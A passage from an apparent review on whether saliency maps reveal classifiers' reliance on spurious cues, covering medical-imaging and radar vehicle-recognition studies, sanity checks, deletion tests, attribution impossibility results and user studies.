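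These networks passed the masking test. They reached an AUC of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask's shape, when trained and tested without the disc, compared with 0.68 on full photographs and 0.78 on the disc alone. The SHAP maps also highlighted the disc, along with the photograph's border, which differed between the three cameras.

Then the researchers enlarged the visible cut-out around the disc for the glaucoma photographs only. With the smallest enlargement they tried, the network trained on cut-outs separated the two classes perfectly. It had learned that a larger disc means glaucoma. Disc size varies between populations, so this network could do worse for groups that were rare in its training data. A heatmap that is bright on the disc wouldn't reveal the problem.

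This experiment also exposes a weakness of masking tests. A mask that follows the target's outline preserves the target's size and shape even when it hides everything inside, so a network can learn from the mask itself.

### An edge that software made

The suspicious cues in the chest X-rays came from hospitals and patients, but software can also add one. Before training a network on brain scans, researchers often run a program that deletes the skull and everything else outside the brain, a step called skull-stripping. This leaves the brain on a black background, with a sharp edge that the scanner did not record.

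Tinauer and colleagues studied this edge using 990 magnetic resonance scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex. Their network classified 71.1% of the scans correctly with the skull left in and 81.6% after skull-stripping. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation were brightest along the brain's boundary.

To check whether the network needed the tissue inside that boundary, they converted every scan to black and white. Voxels (three-dimensional pixels) brighter than a chosen threshold became white and the rest black, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter. Networks trained on the black-and-white scans with the skull stripped out were still right 78.1% to 81.6% of the time, depending on the threshold. With the skull left in, the highest threshold gave better results than the ordinary scans, 78.0% against 71.1%.

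The researchers trained new networks on the black-and-white scans, so these accuracies show that shape is enough for the task, but the original network could still have been using the tissue. The maps link the original network to the new ones. Its maps correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with those of networks trained on skull-stripped black-and-white scans, but at only 0.08 to 0.23 with those of networks trained on scans with the skull.

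Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the network learned a shortcut. The edge is certainly an artefact, but the cue may not be spurious. Brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease, the outline of a stripped brain reflects its volume, and doctors already use brain volume in diagnosis. So the network is probably detecting a real sign of the disease from an artificial line. But it misses any subtler changes in the tissue, and it depends on the stripping program to draw the line the same way every time. Tinauer and colleagues cite several studies in which a different scanner or processing step changed how classifiers behaved.

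### Radar images and the MSTAR vehicles

Researchers have studied reliance on the background in most detail with synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of vehicles. A SAR sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite, and a computer combines the echoes recorded along its path into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. The brightness of each pixel shows how strongly that patch of ground reflected the pulses.

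A vehicle in a SAR image appears as a group of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the radar pulses could not reach. Engineers call the echoes from the surrounding grass, soil and trees clutter. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues remark in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (ATR stands for automatic target recognition) that untrained people can't tell one vehicle from another in these images. A layperson looking at a saliency map can therefore check little more than whether it highlights the vehicle.

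For more than 25 years, the main test for these classifiers has been MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA released it in the 1990s. In the standard test, a network learns from images taken with the radar angled down at 17° and must then recognise the same ten types at 15°. Deep networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

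The vehicles stood on flat grassland, and Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect its echoes. They found that the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the brightness of the clutter varies from class to class, and that it follows the same pattern in the training and test images. A network could therefore use the grass to help identify the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, traces awareness of the problem to papers from 2004 and 2005, in which Schumacher and two co-authors showed that several recognition methods owed their high scores to clutter that the training and test images shared.

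### Three readings of the same kind of map

Saliency maps have not settled whether modern networks use background clutter. Shaya summarises a 2018 paper by Heiligers and Huizing, who applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), a Fraunhofer conference paper, reports by contrast that its network classifies only by the target and that the clutter "plays no role". This finding is also based on Grad-CAM, with support from LIME and SHAP.

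In *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), Grad-CAM also highlighted the background in some radar images, but the paper suggests that the likely reason is that radar images are formed differently from the photographs Grad-CAM was designed for. It proposes a new method whose maps stay on the vehicle.

One paper takes bright clutter in a saliency map as evidence that the network uses a spurious cue, and another takes it as evidence that the map is unsuitable. Either could be right about its own network. But the second interpretation treats a map as better when it highlights the vehicle, and if the network does use the clutter, a method that always highlights the vehicle hides the fault. The new method was tested on a ResNet50, a common design for image classifiers. In a network of the same design, Li and colleagues found that clutter accounted for 38%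 of the contributions to the score.

The 2018 and 2022 papers could also disagree because their networks differ. Two networks trained on the same images can differ in how much they use the background, so both papers may describe their own network correctly. Deciding between these possibilities requires tests that change the images.

### Hiding the clutter from a trained network

Belloni and colleagues started with a network that classified 98% of the MSTAR test images correctly. They then blacked out the vehicle, the shadow or the clutter in every image, without retraining the network. Random guessing among the ten classes would be right about 10% of the time.

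| What the network can see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter lowered the network's score almost as much as hiding the vehicle did. If the clutter played no role, hiding it should have changed nothing. The test used the same network that scored 98%, so it is evidence about what that network uses rather than what another network could have learned.

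This network was not trained on blacked-out images, so the masking itself could have lowered its accuracy. In the "vehicle and clutter" row, only the shadow is masked. A radar shadow is already dark, so painting it black changes the image less than the other masks do, yet accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The network may have used faint details in the shadow, which does contain information about a vehicle's shape and height. But it may also have reacted to the unnatural black patch, and if so, some of the accuracy loss in the other rows has the same cause. Belloni and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with values that resemble clutter in future work.

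The results for the ZIL, a truck, raise a similar doubt. The network correctly classified 97% of the ZIL images with the truck blacked out, and 97% from the clutter alone. It may have learned to identify the truck by the surrounding clutter. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may instead label images "ZIL" whenever it is uncertain. A network that labelled every unfamiliar image "ZIL" would classify all the altered ZIL images correctly without using the clutter.

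Other classes are easier to interpret. The network recognised the ZSU, an air defence vehicle, in 99% of images from the vehicle alone and in 4% from the clutter alone. For the BTR70, an armoured personnel carrier, the figures were 6% from the vehicle and 70% from the clutter. The network therefore relied mainly on the vehicle for one class and heavily on the background for the other. A researcher would conclude that clutter plays no role after looking only at maps of the ZSU, or that the network is useless outside that field after looking only at maps of the BTR70.

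Belloni and colleagues also moved a small black square, 11 pixels wide, across the images and recorded the accuracy at each position. This changes the image much less than blacking out all the clutter. For two carriers, the BTR70 and the BRDM, covering part of the vehicle reduced accuracy less than covering part of the surroundings, which supports the idea that the network used the background to classify them. A test with such a small square can miss redundant cues, though, as in the example of the dog and the grass.

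Some of what the network found around the vehicles may have been legitimate evidence. Pulses can bounce more than once before they return, and their echoes then appear beside the vehicle. Belloni and colleagues note that these echoes carry information about the height of the vehicle's parts. A mask that removes everything except the vehicle and its shadow also removes these echoes.

### How much the share varies

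Li and colleagues summarised such masking results as one Shapley value per region. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and calculated the values from the network's scores for all eight combinations of hidden and visible regions. They repeated this for eight networks and expressed each region's value as a share of the total.

The clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. It was largest in ConvNeXt-Tiny, where the vehicle's share was only 27%. ConvNeXt-Tiny also had the highest accuracy on the test images, 98.2%, so accuracy on MSTAR does not reveal whether a network relies on clutter. The researchers then varied the clutter's brightness at random, so that the ratio between vehicle and clutter brightness no longer matched the class. The clutter's share fell, which confirms that the ratio was part of the cue. The largest networks still used the clutter, apparently by its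 texture.

The shares of 27% to 50% are less exact than they sound. Li and colleagues filled hidden regions with faint random noise instead of black, but seven of the eight combinations are still images that no radar would produce. The shares are averages over the network's responses to these mostly artificial images. They are better evidence that networks differ from each other than that any one network gets, say, 38% of its accuracy from grass.

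### Training a network on the background alone

Training a network on the same kind of masked images it is tested on avoids the problem of unfamiliar images. Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small, a recent image classifier, separately on full images, on images with a square over the vehicle, and on images with everything outside such a square set to zero, and tested each version on the same kind of image. Every result is an average over three training runs.

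Shaya also used a newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, which contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, whereas MSTAR has a single grass field. In ATRNet-STAR's standard test, training and test images come from the same scenes. In a harder test, the network trains in two simple scenes (sandstone and bare soil) and must then recognise vehicles around a factory, in a city and in woodland.

| Test | Full image | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
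|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% to 74.9% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In MSTAR, the background alone is often enough to identify the vehicle. Shaya used squares of two sizes to cover the centre of each image, which is 128 pixels wide. The larger square was 96 pixels wide, and a network given only the remaining 16-pixel frame of grass still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time. Echoes from the vehicle are unlikely to explain this result so far from the centre. The background also gives away the vehicle in ATRNet-STAR, despite that dataset's variety of scenes.

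Shaya used a square mask of the same size for every vehicle, so that the mask would not reveal the vehicle's size. The outline of the optic disc, by comparison, can reveal the answer. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always in the centre, so Shaya also trained a network on the square's position alone. It was right 5.2% of the time, slightly above chance and far below 63.3%.

The table does not show whether the network with 99.1% accuracy uses the grass, because each column comes from a different network. The network trained only on backgrounds had nothing else to learn from. The network trained on full images could have learned to recognise the vehicles and ignore everything around them, since the vehicle alone is enough for 98.5% accuracy. The results are therefore compatible even with the Fraunhofer paper's claim that clutter plays no role. They establish that the background cue is available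 to any network trained on MSTAR. Networks tend to use whatever separates the classes, so there is reason to suspect that the full-image network uses this cue, but the results do not measure whether it does.

The "vehicle only" images also include some background. In ATRNet-STAR the visible square is 80 pixels wide, while the typical box around a vehicle is 45 pixels wide, so about two thirds of the square is shadow and ground. In MSTAR the square is 64 pixels wide and the vehicles measure roughly 40 by 40. Part of the 98.5% could therefore come from clutter near the vehicle.

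### Moving the vehicle to another background

Replacing the background with a different real one is a more informative test, because the network, trained on full images, is still given a full image without black patches. Shaya reports that when Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter in MSTAR test images, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. The vehicles were still in the images, so a network that did not rely on the clutter would have kept most of its accuracy, unless the joins between vehicle and background caused errors.

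The harder test on ATRNet-STAR changes the background without pasting. On the new scenes, the network trained on full images classified 22.8% of the vehicles correctly, while the network that saw only the square around each vehicle classified 30.8% correctly. The second network did better in all three scenes, although it had less information. This is hard to explain unless the full-image network used the background and the new background misled it.

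This difference is small, though, compared with the whole decline. On the scenes they had trained on, the two networks scored 96.8% and 94.7%. On new scenes, accuracy fell by 74 points for the full-image network and by 64 points for the cropped-image network. The ground that remains inside the square may account for some of those 64 points, but the vehicles themselves probably also look different in a new place. If an engineer saw a heatmap highlight the clutter, cropped the clutter away and considered the problem solved, the classifier would still be wrong more than two thirds of the time on new scenes.

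Cropping doesn't help everywhere either. Shaya's network did slightly better on full MSTAR images than on cropped ones, as one would expect when the test images share the background of the training images. By contrast, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, found that the accuracy of two networks trained on MSTAR declined as more of the background was left visible. They conclude that the background prevents a network from learning enough about the target, but their result may depend on the networks they chose or on how they trained them.

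Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, hoping it would attend to the vehicles. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was four to six points more accurate than ConvNeXt-Small on both collections, and Shaya concludes that it relies more on the background. But the result only shows that SARATR-X can learn more from the background when it has nothing else, not that it uses the background more when the vehicle is present. On the new scenes, which provide evidence about that, cropping to the vehicle helped the two networks by similar amounts, 9.3 points for SARATR-X and 8.0 for ConvNeXt-Small.

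A network that recognises MSTAR vehicles partly by the grass around them deserves trust only on more images from the same field. Its 99% accuracy is no evidence that it deserves trust elsewhere.

Heiligers and Huizing's finding fits the other evidence better than the other heatmap paper's does. Clutter had a share of at least 27% in all eight networks that Li and colleagues examined, and Belloni and colleagues' network lost most of its accuracy without clutter. The network in the Fraunhofer paper may be an exception. Swapping the clutter in its test images and counting how many outputs change would test this much better than drawing more maps.

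## Does a saliency map show what the classifier really uses?

If a saliency map shows what a network uses, it should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* on several networks, including Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced its learned settings with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working block by block back to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. If a map of a bird still looks the same once everything the network learned is gone, it can't have been showing how the network recognised birds.

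Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps did not, whatever the network or dataset. Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient back through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the failing maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using a network.

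Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, gave mixed results. The outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the ranking of the pixels stayed similar if one ignored the signs. But with the signs included, the rank correlation between the maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A person looking at a heatmap would easily miss this change. The outline survives because both methods multiply the gradient by a quantity taken from the image, which leaves a trace of the picture even when the gradients are noise.

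Another test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of the training images right. Such a network has memorised the training labels and does no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

These checks are relevant to Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, because if wrecking the network doesn't change the map, it won't change trust based on the map either.

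### Objections to the sanity checks

A map may also look the same for a trained network and a random one because the correct map is the same for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture contains only a digit, so even a random network's output may depend mainly on the digit's pixels. A correct map would then highlight the digit for both networks, and the similarity between the maps would not help us judge the method.

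Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps for a trained network and a random network differ. In one task, they combined two small photographs into a single image, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label was always that of the photograph from a fixed group of five classes. The trained network labeled about 77% of the images correctly. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one.

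So Guided Backpropagation does respond to the network on some tasks, but this doesn't help a user who has an ordinary photograph with one main object in it. The map for such a photograph looks much the same for a good network and a wrecked one, so the user can't tell from it which one they have. Yona and Greenfeld also accept the basic idea of the checks, but they object that both methods pass on suitable tasks, so the checks give no reason to prefer one method over the other.

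Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that if the best map is the one that changes most, the best "explanation" is random noise, because two unrelated noise pictures have almost nothing in common. Gradient maps are speckled, which may partly explain their success in the checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) mentions that random settings may also make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier.

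A faithful map shouldn't change completely either when the top layers are randomised, because the lower layers stay intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever the top layers are, so the lake should be dark on the map before and after. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry numbers past a layer unchanged. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones, and the relevance propagation map hardly changed, as we should expect of a faithful map.

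Binder and colleagues then tested the maps differently, by replacing the 30 regions that each map rated highest with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and relevance propagation found regions that mattered more to the output than those found by the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, so the method that had failed the sanity checks beat the one that had passed. Binder and colleagues recommend using the checks only to see whether a map responds to the network at all, which seems right. If a map doesn't change at all when the network does, that is a reason to reject it as evidence of what the classifier uses, but a map that changes a lot may still be wrong.

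### Networks that follow a known rule

With an ordinary network, nobody has a correct map to compare a saliency map with. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, avoided this problem by training networks to follow rules they had chosen. Their framework, SMERF, uses tiny black images that may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, all in random places, and labels them by a fixed rule. In one simple setting, the label is 1 if the large box is present, and the letter and the small box are irrelevant. In a complex one, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter if it isn't.

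The researchers could generate as many images as they liked, including images that differed in only one object. They used new images of every kind to confirm that each network had learned its rule. They then tested ten leading saliency methods on two simple rules and five complex ones.

Most methods did reasonably well on the simple rules. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did poorly even there, so passing the sanity checks did not make the gradient a good guide to the rule. On the complex rules, none of the ten methods on average reached the researchers' threshold, an overlap between the highlighted pixels and the relevant objects of at least half their combined area. Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and the related method DeepLIFT narrowly passed on a second measure, the share of the total attribution that falls on the relevant objects.

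The maps assigned attribution to irrelevant objects. When a letter appeared next to the large box, part of the box's attribution moved to the letter, although the rule ignored letters. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the comparison, highlighted essentially every object in the researchers' examples, whichever rule the network followed. Someone using these maps to find the rule would have learned very little.

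Some of this failure comes from the limits of heatmaps. Under the complex rule above, an image with a large box and no small box gets the label 0 because the small box is missing, and no method can highlight a missing box. The researchers count the large box as the correct answer here, which is sensible but not the only defensible choice. A network can also follow its rule perfectly while an irrelevant letter slightly raises or lowers its score, and some attribution to the letter would then be faithful.

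The methods are unlikely to do better on real images. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method scored far below the threshold on its worst group of images, even under the simple rules.

### Deleting what the map highlights

A deletion test works on any trained classifier, even one whose rule is unknown. Researchers hide regions of an image in order of attribution, highest first, and record the classifier's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the regions in the same order, so a larger area is better.

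Both tests hide parts of the image, so something has to fill the gaps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measures how much the choice of filler matters. Its classifier, which sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", is a vision transformer. This type of network cuts an image into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others, a step called attention. A patch can therefore be deleted by attention masking, which leaves it out of the computation altogether, so nothing has to fill the gap. The table compares three of the paper's seven saliency methods with deleting patches in random order.

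| Order of deletion | Black fill | Darkest value in the scan | White fill | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, random deletion does almost as well as the best maps and slightly better than HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM. The black value lay far outside the range of the test scans, so the patches probably disrupted the network's output wherever they were placed. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead over random deletion grows from 0.008 to 0.176. Someone who tested only with black patches might have concluded that no saliency method works on this classifier.

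Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of the methods also depends on the fill. The evidence for this is weaker at the top of the table, where the confidence intervals for Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout (a method for transformers that combines attention with gradients) overlap in every column. The classifier was also right on only 57% of the test scans. The researchers rightly reply that a map should be faithful to a poor model too, but the methods might rank differently on a better one.

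Judging the maps by eye would have led to a different ranking. In the malignant example, every method that explains a particular class highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse of these, yet it was one of the two most faithful methods by the deletion test.

Attention masking only works on transformers. For other networks, Poolpol and colleagues mention a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that deletes the highlighted features from the data and retrains the network, so that it is used to the gaps. On this benchmark, several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking of features. But the retrained network may use cues that the original ignored. Other researchers keep the original network and fill the gaps with more realistic values.

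Even with a perfect filling, the result of a deletion test would depend on how importance is defined. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues note in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) that a deletion test is itself a way of calculating importance. A method that comes close to that calculation will score well, whether or not the user had that kind of importance in mind.

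### Questions that attributions cannot answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some questions, no amount of testing will find a good method among those that are complete and linear, which include the popular methods Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's (average) score. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of the individual features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

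The theorem is about how the score behaves when one feature changes within some range around its present value. A user might ask whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the score, or whether the score responds to it at all. The proof rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range that the user asks about.
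- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models with any behaviour in question inside that range, continued outside it by straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

An invented example with a single feature shows why the method fails. The feature is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image. Model A's score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the image, and keeps rising beyond it. Model B's score also starts at 0, but it rises to 0.7 when the feature is 0.8, then falls to 0.5 at the image and 0.3 when the feature is 1.2. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 for both models, since both scores differ from the baseline by 0.5. But increasing the feature slightly from its value in the image raises model A's score and lowers model B's. Because of linearity, the same problem arises in models with many features, since the method must give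 this feature the same attribution as if it were alone.

Now suppose the user must choose between "the score rises" and "the score falls" and sees only the attribution. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a falling score when it does fall, and specificity is the probability of not reporting a fall when the score rises. Both refer to the worst model that fits the description. The theorem states that

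specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches the limit, with 0.5 on both. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours the user might want to tell apart, such as the score responding to this watermark and not responding to it.

This is a worst case, and training might never produce networks like model B. In reply, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained ordinary networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

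The image result is less damaging to saliency maps than it sounds. The researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested what happens when one pixel changes by up to 10% of its range. People who use saliency maps usually want to know whether the classifier relies on a whole region, such as the watermark or the grass. The experiment did not measure how well the maps show this, although the theorem does extend to groups of features.

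The theorem does not apply to some questions. If the model is a weighted sum, all of these methods recover its behaviour. If the user asks only about extremely small changes, the gradient measures their effect directly. The theorem's assumptions also exclude questions about changes large enough to take in the whole baseline. An Integrated Gradients or SHAP value is still a correct share of the difference from the baseline, but it shouldn't be read as a prediction of what the classifier would do with a slightly different image.

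The user can also test a feature without attributions, by changing it many times and watching the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many model runs this takes for a watermark of ten pixels, assuming a limit on how fast the score can change. With about 20,000 runs, a user could test whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%. The test would never raise a false alarm and would detect more than 90% of the models that respond. That is a lot of runs for one watermark, but these error rates are guaranteed if the assumption holds.

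*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because a linear attribution can't capture a highly non-linear model. But Model B has only a single bend, so the difficulty also arises in simple models. The paper's own theorem also shows attribution failing on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. The paper proposes scoring groups of features together, which would suit the dog and the grass better than two separate scores.

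### A faithful map that looks like a fault

Suppose that two sensors feed a classifier, which has to decide whether a signal is +1 or −1. Sensor 1 reads the signal plus some noise, and sensor 2 reads the same noise and nothing else. Wilming and colleagues use this example to show that a map can mislead even when the classifier is perfect:

sensor 1 = signal + noise, sensor 2 = noise

The best model subtracts one reading from the other,

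f = sensor 1 − sensor 2 = signal

and is always right. Its gradient is 1 for sensor 1 and −1 for sensor 2, so a map that ignores signs makes both equally bright. But sensor 2 contains no information about the signal, and a classifier that had only sensor 2 would be guessing. An engineer who knows this and sees sensor 2 light up would suspect a spurious cue, when in fact the model is doing exactly what it should.

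Integrated Gradients can look even worse. If the signal is 1 and the noise is −3, sensor 1 reads −2 and sensor 2 reads −3, and the model correctly outputs 1. With a baseline of zero for both sensors, sensor 1 gets an attribution of −2 and sensor 2 gets +3, so the only sensor that picks up the signal appears as evidence against the right answer. Shapley values with the same baseline give the same attributions.

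A deletion test would not expose any error in these maps. Setting sensor 2 to zero changes the output from 1 to −2, which is the wrong class, so the model does depend on sensor 2. An engineer who mistook this dependence for a fault and removed it would make a perfect classifier give wrong answers.

Statisticians call an input like sensor 2 a suppressor variable. It contains no information about the target by itself, but the model can use it to remove noise from another input. The noise in the two sensors need not be identical. Wilming and colleagues show that in the best linear model, the weight of sensor 2 divided by the weight of sensor 1 is −c × s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the two noises and s₁ and s₂ are their sizes. If c is 0.8 and the noise in sensor 1 is five times as large as the noise in sensor 2, sensor 2 gets four times the weight of sensor 1, with the opposite sign.

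Suppressors can occur in ordinary data too. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to work out whether a reading is high for someone that old. They suggest that lighting or weather could be suppressors in photographs. They list the gradient, relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that attribute importance to suppressors.

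Haufe and colleagues point out that it is ambiguous to say the model "uses" sensor 2. If the noise gets louder, both readings change together and the output stays the same, so the output is statistically independent of sensor 2. But if only sensor 2's reading changes, for example because its cable has come loose, the output changes.

They conclude that an explanation should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) takes the same position. One method meets this requirement in this example by replacing each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output, a measure of how the two vary together. The output equals the signal, which is unrelated to the noise, so sensor 2 gets zero.

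That map would suit a scientist who wants to know where the signal is, but it would be a poor guide for the engineer who maintains the sensors, because it doesn't show that the classifier fails when sensor 2 breaks. The gradient map is faithful in the sense that matters to the engineer. It misleads only someone who takes "the output depends on this" to mean "the model treats this as evidence of the class".

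Training a second classifier on the suspicious input alone helps to tell a suppressor from a spurious cue. A classifier trained only on sensor 2 would do no better than chance, whereas Shaya's network could usually identify an MSTAR vehicle from a frame of grass. The grass therefore predicts the class by itself, although a network might also use it to correct for brightness.

### When the map misses the disease

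Many evaluations of saliency maps measure localisation instead of faithfulness. They check whether the map highlights the object the image is supposed to show. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies baseball bats. People expect it to rely on the bat, but it may have learned to rely on a hitter and a glove. In that case a faithful map would get a bad score because it left out the bat, while a map that highlighted the bat would hide the fault and still get a good score.

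*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) introduces CheXlocalize, a benchmark that tests how well saliency maps locate conditions on chest X-rays. It compares maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions, and also records how well other radiologists locate the same conditions. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did worse than the radiologists. The gap was largest for conditions that were small or had complicated shapes.

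For small targets, this result may well be due to the maps, since a coarse Grad-CAM grid can't trace a small, irregular shape. It could also be due to the classifier. Sourget and colleagues' chest X-ray networks seemed to rely on areas outside the lungs, and a faithful map of such a network would often miss the disease, so it too would get a low localisation score.

An engineer could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the diseased area with realistic healthy tissue and running the classifier again. If the disease score drops sharply even though the map was dark there, the map missed something the classifier uses. If the score hardly changes, the classifier can reach its output without the diseased area, and a map that highlighted it would have given a doctor false reassurance.

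## Can people recognise a flawed classifier from its explanations?

The best-known evidence that people can recognise a flawed classifier from its explanations comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

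The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs but no explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME explanations for the same photographs and answered both questions again.

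| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Trust fell, and the classifier deserved it. (At least one student must have named the snow and trusted the classifier anyway, since 25 and 3 add up to more than 27.)

But the task was easy. Snow is a single, visible cue with an everyday name, and it lies beside the animal, where a heatmap can highlight it separately. Ribeiro and colleagues chose students who already knew about spurious cues, and chose photographs that included a counterexample of each kind. Twelve students had named the snow before they saw any explanation.

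The experiment also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow just by looking at the photographs again. Since the students never judged a sound classifier, the results can't show whether the explanations made them better at telling flawed classifiers from sound ones or only more suspicious of classifiers in general.

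Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to testing discernment, using text classifiers. They showed crowd workers explanations from two classifiers side by side and asked which would do better in the real world. One was the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting". The other was trained on the same data after the researchers removed many of the misleading words. The cleaned version was more accurate on new web pages, 69.0% against 57.3%, but less accurate on the held-out messages, 88.6% against 94.0%. The workers were good at picking the better classifier from the explanations, while choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the worse one.

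*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* lists four designs that researchers have used to test whether explanations help developers, including these two: finding the flaw in one model and choosing between two models. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) object in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that no group in the text experiment chose without explanations. People who saw only the messages and outputs might have done well too.

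### The picture or the caption

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which the researchers knew roughly what the networks relied on. They trained networks on photographs with a caption printed in the image, such as a taxi with the word "cab". The captions were always right for some networks and random for others. All the networks relied much more on the picture than on the caption.

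Fifty crowd workers then looked at maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For the taxi, they thought the caption mattered more than the picture to the network trained with reliable captions, and they saw no clear difference for the network trained with random ones.

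This result probably came from the maps rather than the crowd workers. Whenever one method's maps showed the right answer, the other's did not, so even careful readers would have averaged about 50%. An engineer with only one of these methods would often have drawn the wrong conclusion and found nothing in the maps to reveal the mistake. The maps had this problem even though a printed caption is as easy to see and name as snow.

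### Judging by the maps or by the labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's outputs and saliency maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

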